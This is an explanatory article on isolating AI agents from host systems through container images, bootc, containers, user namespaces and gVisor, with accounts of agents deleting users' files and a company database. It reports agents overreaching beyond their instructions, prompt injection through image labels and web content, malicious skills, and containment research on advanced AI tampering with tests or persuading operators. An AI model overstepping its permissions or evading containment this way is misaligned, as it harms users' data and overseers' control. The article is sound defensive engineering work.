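# Image-based isolation of AI agents from their host systems

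## What image-based isolation is for

Image-based isolation limits the harm an AI agent can do to a computer and makes that harm easy to undo. An operator packages the agent's software as a fixed, versioned copy, starts the agent from that copy, and keeps the running agent apart from the host machine. If the agent deletes the wrong folder or installs something harmful, the operator discards the environment and starts another from the same copy. Administrators have deployed ordinary server software this way for years, but using the method for agents is more recent. Red Hat's Tank OS is one complete system that does so.

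*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A control program sends a language model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and the model returns text. If the text calls for a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a page, the control program runs it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) credits many of the largest gains in agents' reliability to changes around the model rather than to the model itself. Isolation is this kind of change. The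 model often runs on a provider's servers, but the commands run wherever the harness runs, which for many people is their own laptop.

### What an agent inherits

Desktop operating systems grant permissions largely by account, so a program can usually open the same files and use the network in the same way as the user who started it. Ableidinger (2026) writes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits the full network stack, the file system, and the credentials in memory. A deletion command that the model generates therefore runs with the same permissions as one that the user types.

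Many users then deliberately give the agent more access than it inherits. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, automates work across local files, email, calendars and web accounts. Pirch and colleagues point out that it needs the user's account credentials, a key for the language model, local files and third-party plugins to do this. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

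In 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back to a message from the agent saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, and had not restored them. Baude recovered everything through the version history of Dropbox, a file-syncing service, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. No attacker was involved, and nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It could delete the files presumably because it was working with Baude's own access to them.

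### Images, containers and virtual machines

The host is the machine and operating system on which the agent's environment runs. When an agent runs directly under a user's account, the host and the environment are the same, so the agent inherits that account's access. Isolation replaces this inherited access with a list of explicit grants.

An image is a packaged copy of a file system, including its programs, libraries and settings. Starting an environment from an image does not alter the image, so a hundred environments can begin with the same files. Each version has a digest, a cryptographic hash computed from its content. Changing one byte changes the digest, so anyone can compare digests to check that two machines started from the same image.

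A container is a group of processes that the operating system limits to their own file tree, list of running programs and network interfaces. These processes still use the host's kernel, the core program that handles every request to open a file or make a connection. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Processor features separate the virtual machine from the host, so software that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has not reached the host.

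An image fixes what the environment contains when it starts, but doesn't by itself restrict what an agent can do. The container or virtual machine does that, and only to the extent that the operator configures it to. If the user's home folder is attached with write access, an agent in a container started from a perfect image can still delete the user's lecture notes.

### Four sources of bad behaviour

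Agents do damage for different reasons, and a barrier that copes with one may fail against another.

Baude's agent made a mistake. Such mistakes can be large, but they aren't deliberate, and the agent doesn't then look for a way past the barrier. Ordinary file permissions, if set narrowly, stop most mistakes of this kind.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because, in the loop described above, the harness appends a web page or an email to the same conversation that holds the user's request, and the model receives all of it as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. Prompt injection involves an attacker, who usually wants something specific, often the user's data.

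Agents also install software, some of which is malicious or broken. OpenClaw and similar agents use "skills", packages of written guidance that can include programs. Marketplaces offer over a million of them. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. A bad skill can replace a tool the agent already relies on, so that sensible requests do the wrong thing even if the model hasn't been fooled.

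Finally, an agent may knowingly go beyond its instructions. This was a theoretical worry for a long time, but incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 have made it less so. It is not always easy for an outsider to tell such overreach from a mistake. Tom's Hardware separates Baude's case, a plain error, from cases of misplaced initiative, such as a Claude agent that hit an obstacle in April and deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. Whether that deletion was a very bad mistake or overreach depends on what the agent had been told and how it understood it. The difference matters for the design of a barrier because an agent pursuing an aim can search for a way through and learn from failed attempts.

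Developers try to correct these problems in the model itself, and Pirch and colleagues consider that work worthwhile. But they doubt that anyone will make language models reliably resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future. The safety rules in an agent's instruction files only guide the model's output, and later text can override them. Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as operating systems have always treated users, as someone who may well fall for a phishing email and whose mistakes the system must survive. I know of no good objection to this for mistakes and injected instructions.

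For mistakes and injected instructions this argument is hard to resist. It is less comfortable for an agent that probes the system underneath.

### Five goals, and how to test them

The usual claims for image-based isolation are easy to make, so each is worth stating with a test that a system could fail.

The main goal is to limit what the agent can modify. To test the isolation, the operator lists every place the agent may change, gives a test program exactly the agent's permissions, lets it try to write and delete everywhere, and compares the host before and after. Every change should be in a listed place. Telling the agent itself to be destructive is a poor substitute, because the model may refuse, which would leave the barrier untested.

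Having an agent work on a copy of the files does not always protect the originals. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the mechanism is ordinary.

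Another goal is to start every run from a known condition. To test this, a tester leaves marks during one run, such as an altered program, a changed setting or a stray file in an obscure location, then starts a new run and looks for them. The system passes if all the marks are gone and the files match the image's digest. Most operators will want the agent to keep some memory between runs. The known condition is then the image plus that memory, so testing the image alone is not enough.

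Recovery should be quick. A team can test this by destroying a working environment without warning and measuring both the time it takes to return to normal and the work lost. The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory by accident after asking Claude for a script to tidy up after agents. A test in the script correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's own clean-up step reused the same variable and deleted the directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from Git (which stores successive versions of code), session logs and other scraps. An image would have restored his programs but not his week of work, which required a backup or a snapshot (a saved copy of the environment at one moment).

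Organisations that run many agents also want their machines to be identical. They can check this by collecting the digest from every machine and comparing it with the approved one, allowing differences only in places set aside for local data. If the digests match, a test on one machine is evidence about the rest, and one corrected image repairs them all. Because a flawed image would also affect every machine, there is reason to try a new version on a few first.

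The last goal is to show what changed. To test this, one person makes changes inside the environment, some of them disguised, and a second person tries to list them using only the record. The record must be stored where the agent cannot write. In the junction case it was not, and the clean-up destroyed Git's stored history along with the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. Pirch and colleagues found no system logging of the kind operating systems provide in three of the four agents they studied, and only partial logging in the fourth, NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a secure runtime.

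### Modifying, reading and sending

These goals all concern changes to a machine, and an image mainly limits what an agent can modify. It does less to stop the agent from reading data it should not see or sending data out. If the operator attaches a folder of contracts as read-only, the agent cannot damage the contracts, but it can read every page and, if it has an open network connection, send them out. Preventing that takes other components, such as an egress filter, which controls which outside addresses the agent may contact.

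The difference matters because modification can often be undone, but disclosure can't. Baude got his files back, but Dropbox's version history would not have helped him if the agent had emailed them to a stranger.

What an agent sends can also change something elsewhere. With the right credentials, an agent can cancel an order, empty a mailbox or place a trade. These changes happen on somebody else's server, so resetting the agent's own environment does not undo them. The agent that destroyed the company database in April did so by deleting a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting provider, so a clean image on the machine that issued the command would not have saved the database.

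### Confinement before agents

Computer scientists long ago separated the problem of unauthorized access from the problem of leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer's program that calls an untrusted service. He thought designers already knew how to stop the service from reading or changing data without permission, at least well enough to run it safely. He asked how to stop it from leaking the data that the customer had to give it. He observed that bad work shows in the service's output, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

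Lampson first required that a confined program be memoryless, so that it cannot store data in one call and release it in another. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would then be enough, but he rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His more workable rule was that any program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Data could still leak through the service's legitimate outputs, such as Lampson's example of a bill whose figures encode a message, and through what he called covert channels, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed. He required that the caller determine what goes out through both, and that the operating system enforce the caller's choice for covert channels, even if this meant slowing the program down. A customer willing to accept some leakage might only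 limit its rate.

Image-based isolation does well on the part of the problem that Lampson regarded as more or less solved. Starting from a fresh image also makes an agent memoryless, provided that nothing carries over. Total isolation is still impractical, because most agents have to reach a model on a provider's server before they can do anything. An agent's emails and code changes are like the bill, in that the user wants them but they can also contain things the user doesn't want.

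Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, were concerned with a different danger, that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match humans at most cognitive tasks. They took seriously the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation and more resources. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), had noted that even testing such a system might be unsafe, because the system could tamper with the test or talk its operators into something dangerous. Their container therefore had to protect the tests, the monitoring and the hardware as well as the outside world. They pointed out that disconnecting the machine from the internet does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware.

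They asked for several different kinds of barriers, layered so that a single flaw would not open the whole system. They did so because every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They also wanted tripwires, monitors that shut the system down at signs of trouble, in places where the AI could neither disable nor study them.

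Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens the people who use it. They called virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes light containment, which is convenient enough for researchers who do not expect trouble but unlikely to hold a superintelligent system. Medium containment adds a modest burden, and one of their examples is preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. A full reset would do this. Heavy containment might restrict the system to a few yes-or-no answers, in shuffled order. Few developers would accept that, and Babcock and colleagues also worried that a container could be so awkward that a researcher would break something critical to get around it. They considered even a good container "not a long-term solution", only a way to keep testing while someone works out how to build a system that does not need it.

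## How an image fixes the software an agent starts with

A full reset, which Babcock and colleagues would count as medium containment, requires an exact starting state to return to. Someone who sets up a machine by hand, installing programs and editing settings as needed, can rarely recreate that state after a few weeks, because nobody remembers every step. To make an image, a program carries out the steps once and saves the result.

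### From build file to running agent

The work starts with a build file, a short text that programmers call a Dockerfile or Containerfile. A minimal one for an agent might read:

```
FROM debian:13
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y ripgrep
COPY agent/ /opt/agent/
```

The FROM line takes an existing Debian Linux image as the base, RUN installs the search tool ripgrep, and COPY adds the agent's program. The builder runs the lines in order and saves the file changes from each one as a layer (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, 2026). The ripgrep layer therefore records only the files that the installation added, changed or removed.

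The builder also writes two small text files, a configuration and a manifest. The configuration records how to start the program and, as an example from iximiuz Labs shows, lists the digest of every layer. The manifest lists the configuration and the layers, each by type, size and digest. In the manifest that the CD Foundation (2022) prints for busybox, a tiny set of Linux tools, the configuration is 1,497 bytes and the first layer is 755,724 bytes.

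The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Finding a different file with the same digest by trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts, which is out of the question. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI image spec*, the industry standard for the format, arranges the parts of an image so that each item contains the digests of the items below it. Writing H for the hash function:

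image digest = H(manifest), where the manifest contains H(configuration), H(layer 1), H(layer 2) and H(layer 3)

One short value therefore fixes every file in the image.

The developer uploads the image to a registry, a server that stores images for others to download, and usually gives it a tag such as "latest" or "2.1". The developer can move the tag to a different image at any time, whereas a digest always refers to the same content. A machine that needs the image requests the manifest, downloads the configuration and whichever layers it lacks, and checks the downloads by recomputing their digests. Container software such as Docker or Podman then stacks the layers and starts the program that the configuration specifies.

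### Changing one tool

Suppose the developer moves to a newer version of the search tool and builds the image again. With invented and shortened digests, the result looks like this:

| Part | Old image | New image |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: base system | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Layer 2: search tool | 9c07 | **e52b** |
| Layer 3: agent program | 71d8 | 71d8 |
| Configuration | b460 | **08ce** |
| Manifest (the image's digest) | 5d19 | **c7f3** |

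The tool's layer has a new digest, and so do the configuration and the manifest, because both contain that layer's digest. The layer above it, which holds the agent's program, keeps its digest because a layer's digest covers only that layer's own changes. A machine with the old image downloads only the changed layer and the new configuration and manifest, which are small text files. It must download the whole layer even if only one file in it changed. *Delivering the OS via OCI images* (2026), a talk at the All Systems Go! conference, proposed fetching only the changed files, because downloading whole layers can congest the network when the image holds an entire operating system.

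The table assumes that the builder packs the agent's program into exactly the same bytes the second time, which does not always happen. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language from its published build file and compared the five layers with those on Docker Hub, the largest public registry. Three matched, including the 60-megabyte layer of Go tools, which sits above a layer that did not match. The other two differed in size by nine and two bytes because of timestamps and similar metadata, and these differences gave the whole image a different digest.

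### Where the agent's writes go

An image's layers stay read-only while a container runs. The container software adds an empty writable layer on top and presents the stack to the agent as a single file tree. When the agent reads a file, the kernel returns the copy from the highest layer that has one. When the agent edits a file that came with the image, the kernel first copies it into the writable layer and then changes the copy, a method called copy-on-write. When the agent deletes such a file, the kernel puts a marker in the writable layer to hide the original.

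If an agent overwrites the search tool with a broken script, every later search in that container runs the script. Other containers started from the same image still have the working tool. If the operator discards the damaged container and its writable layer, a replacement started from the image will have the working tool too. This does not apply to files in folders attached from the host.

Deleting a file in a later layer of an image only hides it. If one line of a build file copies in an access key and a later line deletes it, anyone who downloads the lower layer can still read the key. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 decoy images containing keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first hundred images, strangers' programs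 tried the median Amazon key after 51 seconds and every one within 15 minutes. The programs downloaded just the layers likely to hold keys and almost never ran the images. Their operators or the operators' customers later emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, though nobody spent anything on the keys with restricted permissions. An agent needs such a key to reach its model, so the operator has to supply it after the build.

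### Images that boot a whole machine

An ordinary container image doesn't fix the host's software, including the kernel that the container uses, but a bootable image does. The open-source tool bootc installs and updates bootable images, and Red Hat used it for Tank OS. The developer writes the same kind of build file as for a container and uploads the image to the same kind of registry, but the image also holds a kernel, under /usr/lib/modules, and the program that starts everything else. Each version on the disk has its own entry in the boot menu. According to Red Hat's *Managing file systems in image mode for RHEL* (RHEL is the company's commercial Linux), an entry consists of a kernel, a small start-up file system and a hash that identifies the files to use.

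An update begins when an administrator or a timer runs the upgrade command. bootc fetches the current manifest from the registry, and if there is a new image, it downloads the missing layers and prepares the new version beside the running one, which stays unchanged. bootc's *Managing upgrades* describes this as an A/B style of update. At shutdown, bootc merges the settings and writes a new boot entry, and the machine then boots into the new version. By default, this happens at any shutdown, including one meant only to clear a fault. *Control image mode updates with download-only via bootc* (Shash and Shi, 2026) describes a mode that lets administrators control when a downloaded update takes effect.

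If the new version has problems, bootc's rollback command puts the previous boot entry first again without downloading anything, and discards any update that was still waiting. Red Hat's *Performing rollbacks from an updated operating system* warns that the update timer will reinstall the rejected image within one to three hours unless the administrator turns off automatic updates.

Administrators can see the digests of both the running version and the one held in reserve. The version number alone may not distinguish them. In an example from Red Hat's *Rolling back bootc systems*, both images have the version number 9.20250326.0, but their digests differ and their timestamps are about sixteen minutes apart.

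Updates and rollbacks treat the main directories differently. The table is based on bootc's *Filesystem* documentation and its manual page on rollback. It applies to systems that use composefs, the read-only file system that the project strongly recommends.

| Directory | While the machine runs | After an update | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| /usr (programs and libraries) | Read-only | New image's files | Previous image's files |
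| /etc (settings) | Writable, changes persist | New defaults merged with local changes | Settings as the previous version had them |
| /var (logs, databases, home directories) | Writable, changes persist | Unchanged | Unchanged |

To merge /etc, bootc starts with the new image's defaults and applies any changes that were made to the old defaults on the machine. If a file has changed both in the image and on the machine, bootc keeps the machine's version, according to Fedora's documentation. So if an agent gains administrator rights and loosens the file that controls who else may have them, the loosened version stays even after the machine updates to an image with a stricter one.

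bootc copies the image's files into /var only once, at installation, and all versions of the system share that one /var. bootc's developers chose this so that rolling back to an older database program would not also roll back the database. A rollback likewise leaves an agent's memory in /var unchanged. Administrators can also make either the whole root file system or just /etc writable, with changes discarded at every reboot.

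### Three things people call reproducible

Red Hat describes an operating system built from an image as a "versioned, reproducible artifact". "Reproducible" can refer to any of three properties, and a system can have the weakest without the other two.

The weakest is that every machine runs the same content, as matching digests show. This doesn't require anyone to be able to rebuild the image. A team can build once, test the result on a laptop and deploy that same build everywhere, as Facina (2026) recommends in *Test and deploy bootable containers with bootc virtualization kit (bcvk)*.

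Malka and colleagues define rebuildability as whether a recipe's build still finishes, regardless of what it produces. They distinguish it from functional reproducibility, which requires the rebuilt image to have the same components at the same versions. Solarin tried to build images for 2,000 actively maintained GitHub projects and succeeded for 1,123. About 44 per cent failed, but some of those failures came from timeouts and inaccessible repositories, so the share of broken build files is lower.

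The strictest property is that a rebuild matches the original bit for bit. Solarin built each of the 1,123 images twice and compared the digests. Only 30 (2.7 per cent) were identical. Making the build tools use fixed timestamps made another 209 match, but 884 (78.7 per cent) still differed. Of the differing pairs that Solarin inspected, 43 per cent contained stray log files and 37 per cent contained leftover caches. Both builds ran on one platform with the same tools, so a rebuild a year later on a different computer would presumably match less often.

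The three-line build file above gives only identical machines. Its base, debian:13, is a tag, and its install line fetches whatever version of the search tool the package archive currently offers. A developer who builds it today gets an image with a digest, and a hundred machines can run that image. In a month the Debian project may have moved the tag and the archive may have a newer tool, so the same three lines can then produce different software. Red Hat's build file for Tank OS has the same problem because its base is tagged "latest". If each machine downloads "latest" for itself, even identical machines are not guaranteed, because downloads on different days may receive different images.

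The remedy is pinning, which means writing the base image's digest and each package's exact version into the build file. Solarin gives an example with Flask, a library for web programs. Two builds differed when the base was specified by tag and the packages had no versions. Pinning the base by digest and Flask to version 3.0.0, and fixing the timestamp, made the builds identical bit for bit.

An operator can recover without rebuilding the image as long as a copy of it survives. Bit-for-bit rebuilding lets outsiders check that a published image came from the published source. They can rebuild the image and compare digests, which would differ if a compromised build server had added something. Only about one build file in five passes even the lenient test, so most users can't make this check and have to trust whoever built the image.

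### Checking the image at boot and at every read

Comparing digests at download catches any alteration in transit, but doesn't establish who made the image. To establish that, the publisher signs the digest with a private key, and the machine accepts only images with a valid signature from a trusted key. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) introduced a standard way to store a signature in the registry as a separate item linked to the image.

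Neither check helps if somebody alters the files after installation. A read-only file system stops ordinary programs from changing them, but an intruder with full control of the machine may still be able to. With Secure Boot, the computer's firmware checks the signature on the start-up software, but on a general-purpose Linux system this typically covers little beyond the kernel, according to Red Hat.

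Sealed images extend the check to the rest of the operating system. According to bootc's *composefs backend* documentation, the developer computes a SHA-512 digest of the entire root file system during the build and embeds it in a signed file together with the kernel. At boot, the firmware checks the signature, and the start-up software then checks the file system against the embedded digest. composefs presents the image's files as one read-only tree, and a kernel feature called fs-verity checks each file's content as programs read it. If a file has changed since the build, the kernel returns an error instead of the content.

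The seal leaves out /etc and /var because they have to stay writable. Fedora notes that Podman keeps its container images under /var by default, so on a machine that runs its agent in a container, the seal covers the operating system but may well not cover the agent's own software. The technique is also new. Red Hat offers it as a technology preview in RHEL 10.2, and the sealed Fedora images announced in Planet KDE's *Sealed Fedora Atomic Desktop bootable container images* carry test keys and a warning against production use. bootc's documentation calls the feature experimental and lists as a known problem that sealed systems currently run only with SELinux enforcement switched off. SELinux confines programs more tightly than file permissions do, so an operator who adopted the feature in that state would protect the host's files but weaken the barrier around the agent.

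A sealed machine refuses altered files, and measured boot lets another computer check what the machine started. Before starting the next component, each stage of start-up hashes it and sends the hash, m, to a security chip called a TPM. The chip replaces its stored value r with H(r, m), a hash of the two together. Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value, so later software can't erase earlier entries. The chip signs the final value, and a server compares it with the value that an approved image would produce.

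Help Net Security's *Amutable Foundations is a Linux system with no SSH* (2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, which opened for private preview in October 2026. Each machine sends signed reports at boot and at regular intervals, and the operator can withhold database passwords from any machine that doesn't match its declared state. Amutable also puts configuration inside the signed images, which avoids the gap that /etc leaves in a sealed image. The machines are very bare, however, and *Amutable Foundations*, the company's technical overview, lists the lack of a shell and the usual language interpreters as a security property. Most agents work by running commands, so they would need a container or virtual machine that includes those tools.

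### When a valid image is a bad one

These checks show only whether content matches what somebody published or approved, not whether it is safe, as users of Trivy found out in March 2026. Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches images and other software for known flaws and exposed passwords. Many teams run it automatically, with access to their credentials.

On 19 March attackers with stolen publishing credentials released a malicious Trivy, version 0.69.4, on GitHub and several image registries. It ran the real scanner while stealing passwords and keys. The release stayed up for about three hours, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Сканер Trivy взломан в ходе атаки на цепочку поставок* (2026). The attackers also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags in a companion project on GitHub for around twelve hours, so people who had chosen an old, trusted version number still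 received the malicious code. Three days later two more malicious images appeared on Docker Hub, and the "latest" tag pointed to one of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images*.

The attackers could publish because Aqua had missed some credentials when it replaced them after an earlier intrusion on 1 March. The digests worked as designed, so each machine received exactly what the attackers had uploaded. A machine pinned to the digest of 0.69.3, the last clean release, would have been safe, but one pinned to 0.69.4 on the day it came out would have kept getting the malware. Signatures have the same weakness. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) considers an attacker who has taken over a publisher's signing identity and whose image therefore passes the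 checks. Once someone notices, the remaining option is to revoke the identity, block the bad digest and rebuild.

The theft led to others. Checkmarx, another security company, traced an intrusion into its own systems to the Trivy attack. Хакер's *У компании Checkmarx похитили данные из приватных репозиториев на GitHub* (2026) reports that malicious images of Checkmarx's scanner KICS were in the official Docker Hub repository for about an hour and a half on 22 April. Among other things, the images targeted configuration files for Claude. Users were afterwards advised to refer to software by fixed hashes instead of tags.

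A flaw in a registry can expose images to tampering even when their publishers have made no mistake. In September 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Hub that could have let attackers replace images in other people's repositories, though it found no sign that anyone had done so, according to SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse*. Such a flaw could affect many downloads. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) counted about 664 billion downloads across 12.7 million public repositories on Docker Hub.

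Images can also carry prompt injection. The security firm Noma Labs found that Ask Gordon, Docker's AI assistant, could mistake text in an image's descriptive labels for instructions and act on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* reports that Docker fixed this in November 2025. The labels are part of the image, so its digest and any signature would have been valid.

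Pinning everything by digest would have protected most users from the Trivy attack, but a pinned image also stops receiving fixes. The security company Kaspersky scanned 100 Docker Hub images and found critical vulnerabilities in 64 of them, according to IT-Online's *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (2026). Kaspersky sells the scanner that produced this figure, and attackers can't always reach a flaw in an image. Even so, outdated software is a risk, especially the browser of an agent that opens untrusted web pages all day, so operators who pin images have to keep updating the pin, scanning and testing each new image before deploying it.

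## How containers and virtual machines separate the agent from the host

An operator who has scanned, pinned and tested an image can run much the same files behind boundaries of very different strength. The systems-software blog Cloudkernels demonstrates this with opencode, an open-source coding agent. One command runs the agent's image as an ordinary container. Once the operator rebuilds the image to include a kernel, the same command with one extra option runs it as a small virtual machine.

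Following two requests from the agent to the hardware makes these boundaries easier to compare. Programs make such requests to the kernel through system calls, of which Linux has more than 300. In the first request, the agent adds a line to notes.txt. In the second, it runs dmesg, which reads the kernel's log through the syslog system call. The log contains details about the machine's hardware and drivers that could help an intruder.

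With no boundary, both calls go straight to the host's kernel. For the write, the kernel checks that the user's account may change the file, its file-system code finds the part of the disk to change, and a driver sends the data there. For dmesg, the kernel returns its log if the account has permission to read it.

### Containers

Container software on Linux builds a container from several kernel features, because the kernel has no single container feature. *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (Grattafiori, 2016) lists these features, and the list has changed little since.

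Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 2* explains that namespaces restrict what a process can see of the host. A container has separate namespaces for its file tree, its list of programs and its network interfaces. Ordinary programs have namespaces too, but most of them share one set, which 238 processes were using on the machine that Datadog Security Labs examined. If an operator gives an agent its own file tree and attaches only a project folder, the agent has no path to the user's other files, such as lecture notes.

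Control groups limit how much of the machine a group of processes can use. An example command in Xebia's *containers are not automatically secure* limits a container to 256 megabytes of memory and one processor. If the agent starts a program that keeps consuming memory, the kernel kills a process inside the container before the rest of the machine runs short of memory.

Root, the Linux administrator account, can normally do almost anything. The kernel divides its powers into about forty capabilities, such as loading a driver or sending hand-made network packets, and checks each one separately, so a process can run as root and lack most of them. The developer Tianon recommends dropping every capability and adding back only those the program needs. Ordinary applications almost never need the one for sending hand-made packets.

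The last feature, seccomp, filters system calls. Before the kernel acts on a call, it runs a small program that checks the call's number and numeric arguments and can refuse the call. The filter can't read a file name, because the argument holds only the memory address where the name is stored. It can therefore block all mounting of file systems, but it can't let the agent open one file and not another. The file tree and file permissions determine which files the agent can open.

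When an agent in a container writes to notes.txt, it makes the same call to the same kernel as before. The filter allows the call because almost every program has to write files. The kernel looks up notes.txt in the container's file tree and checks the permissions. If the file came with the image, the kernel first copies it into the writable layer. The host's file-system code and disk driver then write the data to disk. The second request, running dmesg, ends with an error because Docker's default filter blocks the syslog call, as *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) points out.

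A container's boundary holds only if the container software sets up every restriction correctly and the host's kernel has no exploitable flaw in any part that a permitted system call can reach. The second condition is hard to meet because the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. One machine uses only a fraction of them, but a single flaw in that fraction may be enough for an escape.

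Operators can also break the isolation themselves, even when the code has no flaws. Docker's "privileged" option turns off most of the restrictions, and people often use it when a program fails inside a container for no obvious reason. Tianon advises never using it, because a single extra capability or attached folder will nearly always solve the problem.

### Why read-only files do not protect the kernel

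An agent may still be able to damage a system whose files are all read-only. An ordinary container image has no kernel, so the host's kernel enforces the read-only rule each time a program tries to write. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw changes the kernel's working memory, not a file in the image. The kernel may then stop enforcing that rule or any other, and the attacker can read the rest of the machine while every file in the image still matches its digest.

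Once an attacker has altered the host's kernel, discarding the container does not help, because the replacement runs on the same kernel. A sealed host image does not help either, because fs-verity checks only files and the altered kernel is already in memory. Restarting the host loads a clean kernel, but the attacker may already have changed settings or data that survive the restart.

### Root inside a rootless container

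Linux identifies users by number, and root is user 0. In a container that Docker starts with its default settings on Linux, user 0 is also user 0 on the host, and only the restrictions above limit what it can do. A user namespace can map user numbers in the container to different numbers on the host, and rootless containers depend on this mapping.

Suppose Anna's account on the host is user 1000, and the administrator has allotted her 65,536 spare numbers, called subordinate numbers, starting at 100000. When Anna starts a container with Podman, the default mapping gives her own number to root inside the container and spare numbers to everyone else. For user n inside the container:

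host number = 1000 if n = 0  
host number = 100000 + (n − 1) if n is between 1 and 65,536

Podman's "keep-id" option instead gives Anna the same number inside and outside:

host number = 100000 + n if n is below 1000  
host number = 1000 if n = 1000  
host number = 100000 + (n − 1) if n is between 1001 and 65,536

| User inside the container | Host user, default mapping | Host user, keep-id |
|---|---|---|
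| 0 (root) | 1000 (Anna) | 100000 |
| 1 | 100000 | 100001 |
| 999 | 100998 | 100999 |
| 1000 | 100999 | 1000 (Anna) |
| 1001 | 101000 | 101000 |

If Anna attaches a folder she owns to the container, an agent running as root inside can change notes.txt in that folder under the default mapping, because the host's kernel treats the agent as Anna. An agent running as user 1000 inside is user 100999 on the host, so the kernel refuses the write unless Anna has opened the folder to everyone. Keep-id is convenient for project folders because the agent can run as user 1000 and edit the file, and the file still belongs to Anna.

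The mapping also affects how much damage an escape can do. If a fault in the container software lets a process escape, the process keeps its host number. As user 100999, it owns almost nothing on the host. As user 1000, it can read and delete everything Anna can, including her documents and access keys, though it still isn't the administrator. Rootless containers therefore protect the machine better than they protect the files of the person who started the agent, which usually matter more on a personal laptop.

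The first row of the table makes keep-id look safer than it is. Root inside the container is only user 100000 on the host, but it can normally switch to any other user in the mapping, including user 1000. An agent that can use sudo (which runs programs as root) in a keep-id container can therefore still act as Anna. The "no-new-privileges" setting, one of those Tianon recommends, stops sudo from working.

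User namespaces don't protect against a flaw in the kernel itself, because the kernel translates the user IDs. They even add some risk of this kind by letting ordinary users reach kernel code that only administrators could reach before, such as the code for mounting file systems, which has flaws too. They are probably still worth using for most people, since an escaped process without administrator rights can do much less.

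### gVisor: a second kernel in software

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a program that behaves like a kernel between the container and the host. As Cloudkernels describes it, gVisor intercepts the container's system calls, handles as many as it can itself, and forwards the rest, such as those for reading and writing data, to the host.

The dmesg command shows the difference. Perot and Chen ran it inside gVisor and got a log that began "Starting gVisor..." and included a joke about "DeFUSEing fork bombs". gVisor had generated this log itself, so the output contained no information about the host's hardware.

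A write has to involve the host's kernel, because the data must reach a real disk. gVisor receives the agent's call, finds notes.txt in its own file tree and checks the permissions. It then makes its own request to the host's kernel, which writes the data. Because the request comes from gVisor, the agent's program doesn't control which calls reach the host, or in what form.

To escape, an attacker would normally have to find a flaw in gVisor and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. The developers wrote gVisor in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws. The host's kernel still has to be sound, but an attacker can reach much less of it.

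Perot and Chen used gVisor to run three agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, each in its own sandbox. OpenClaw ran as root. Hermes Agent could run code in a separate sandbox that had every capability enabled and contained a complete Docker engine. Either choice would be worrying in an ordinary container, but Perot and Chen considered both safe because gVisor applies these privileges only within the environment it creates, not to the host. When they needed a browser from a project they thought might be "fishy", they also built its image in a temporary gVisor sandbox.

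A post on gVisor's own site shows that agent software can run on gVisor, but not that gVisor can withstand an attack. Not all of the software ran unchanged. Docker's usual way of looking up containers by name failed for one service, so the setup needed fixed network addresses. A program that depends on a kernel feature gVisor lacks may not run at all.

### MicroVMs: a second kernel behind hardware

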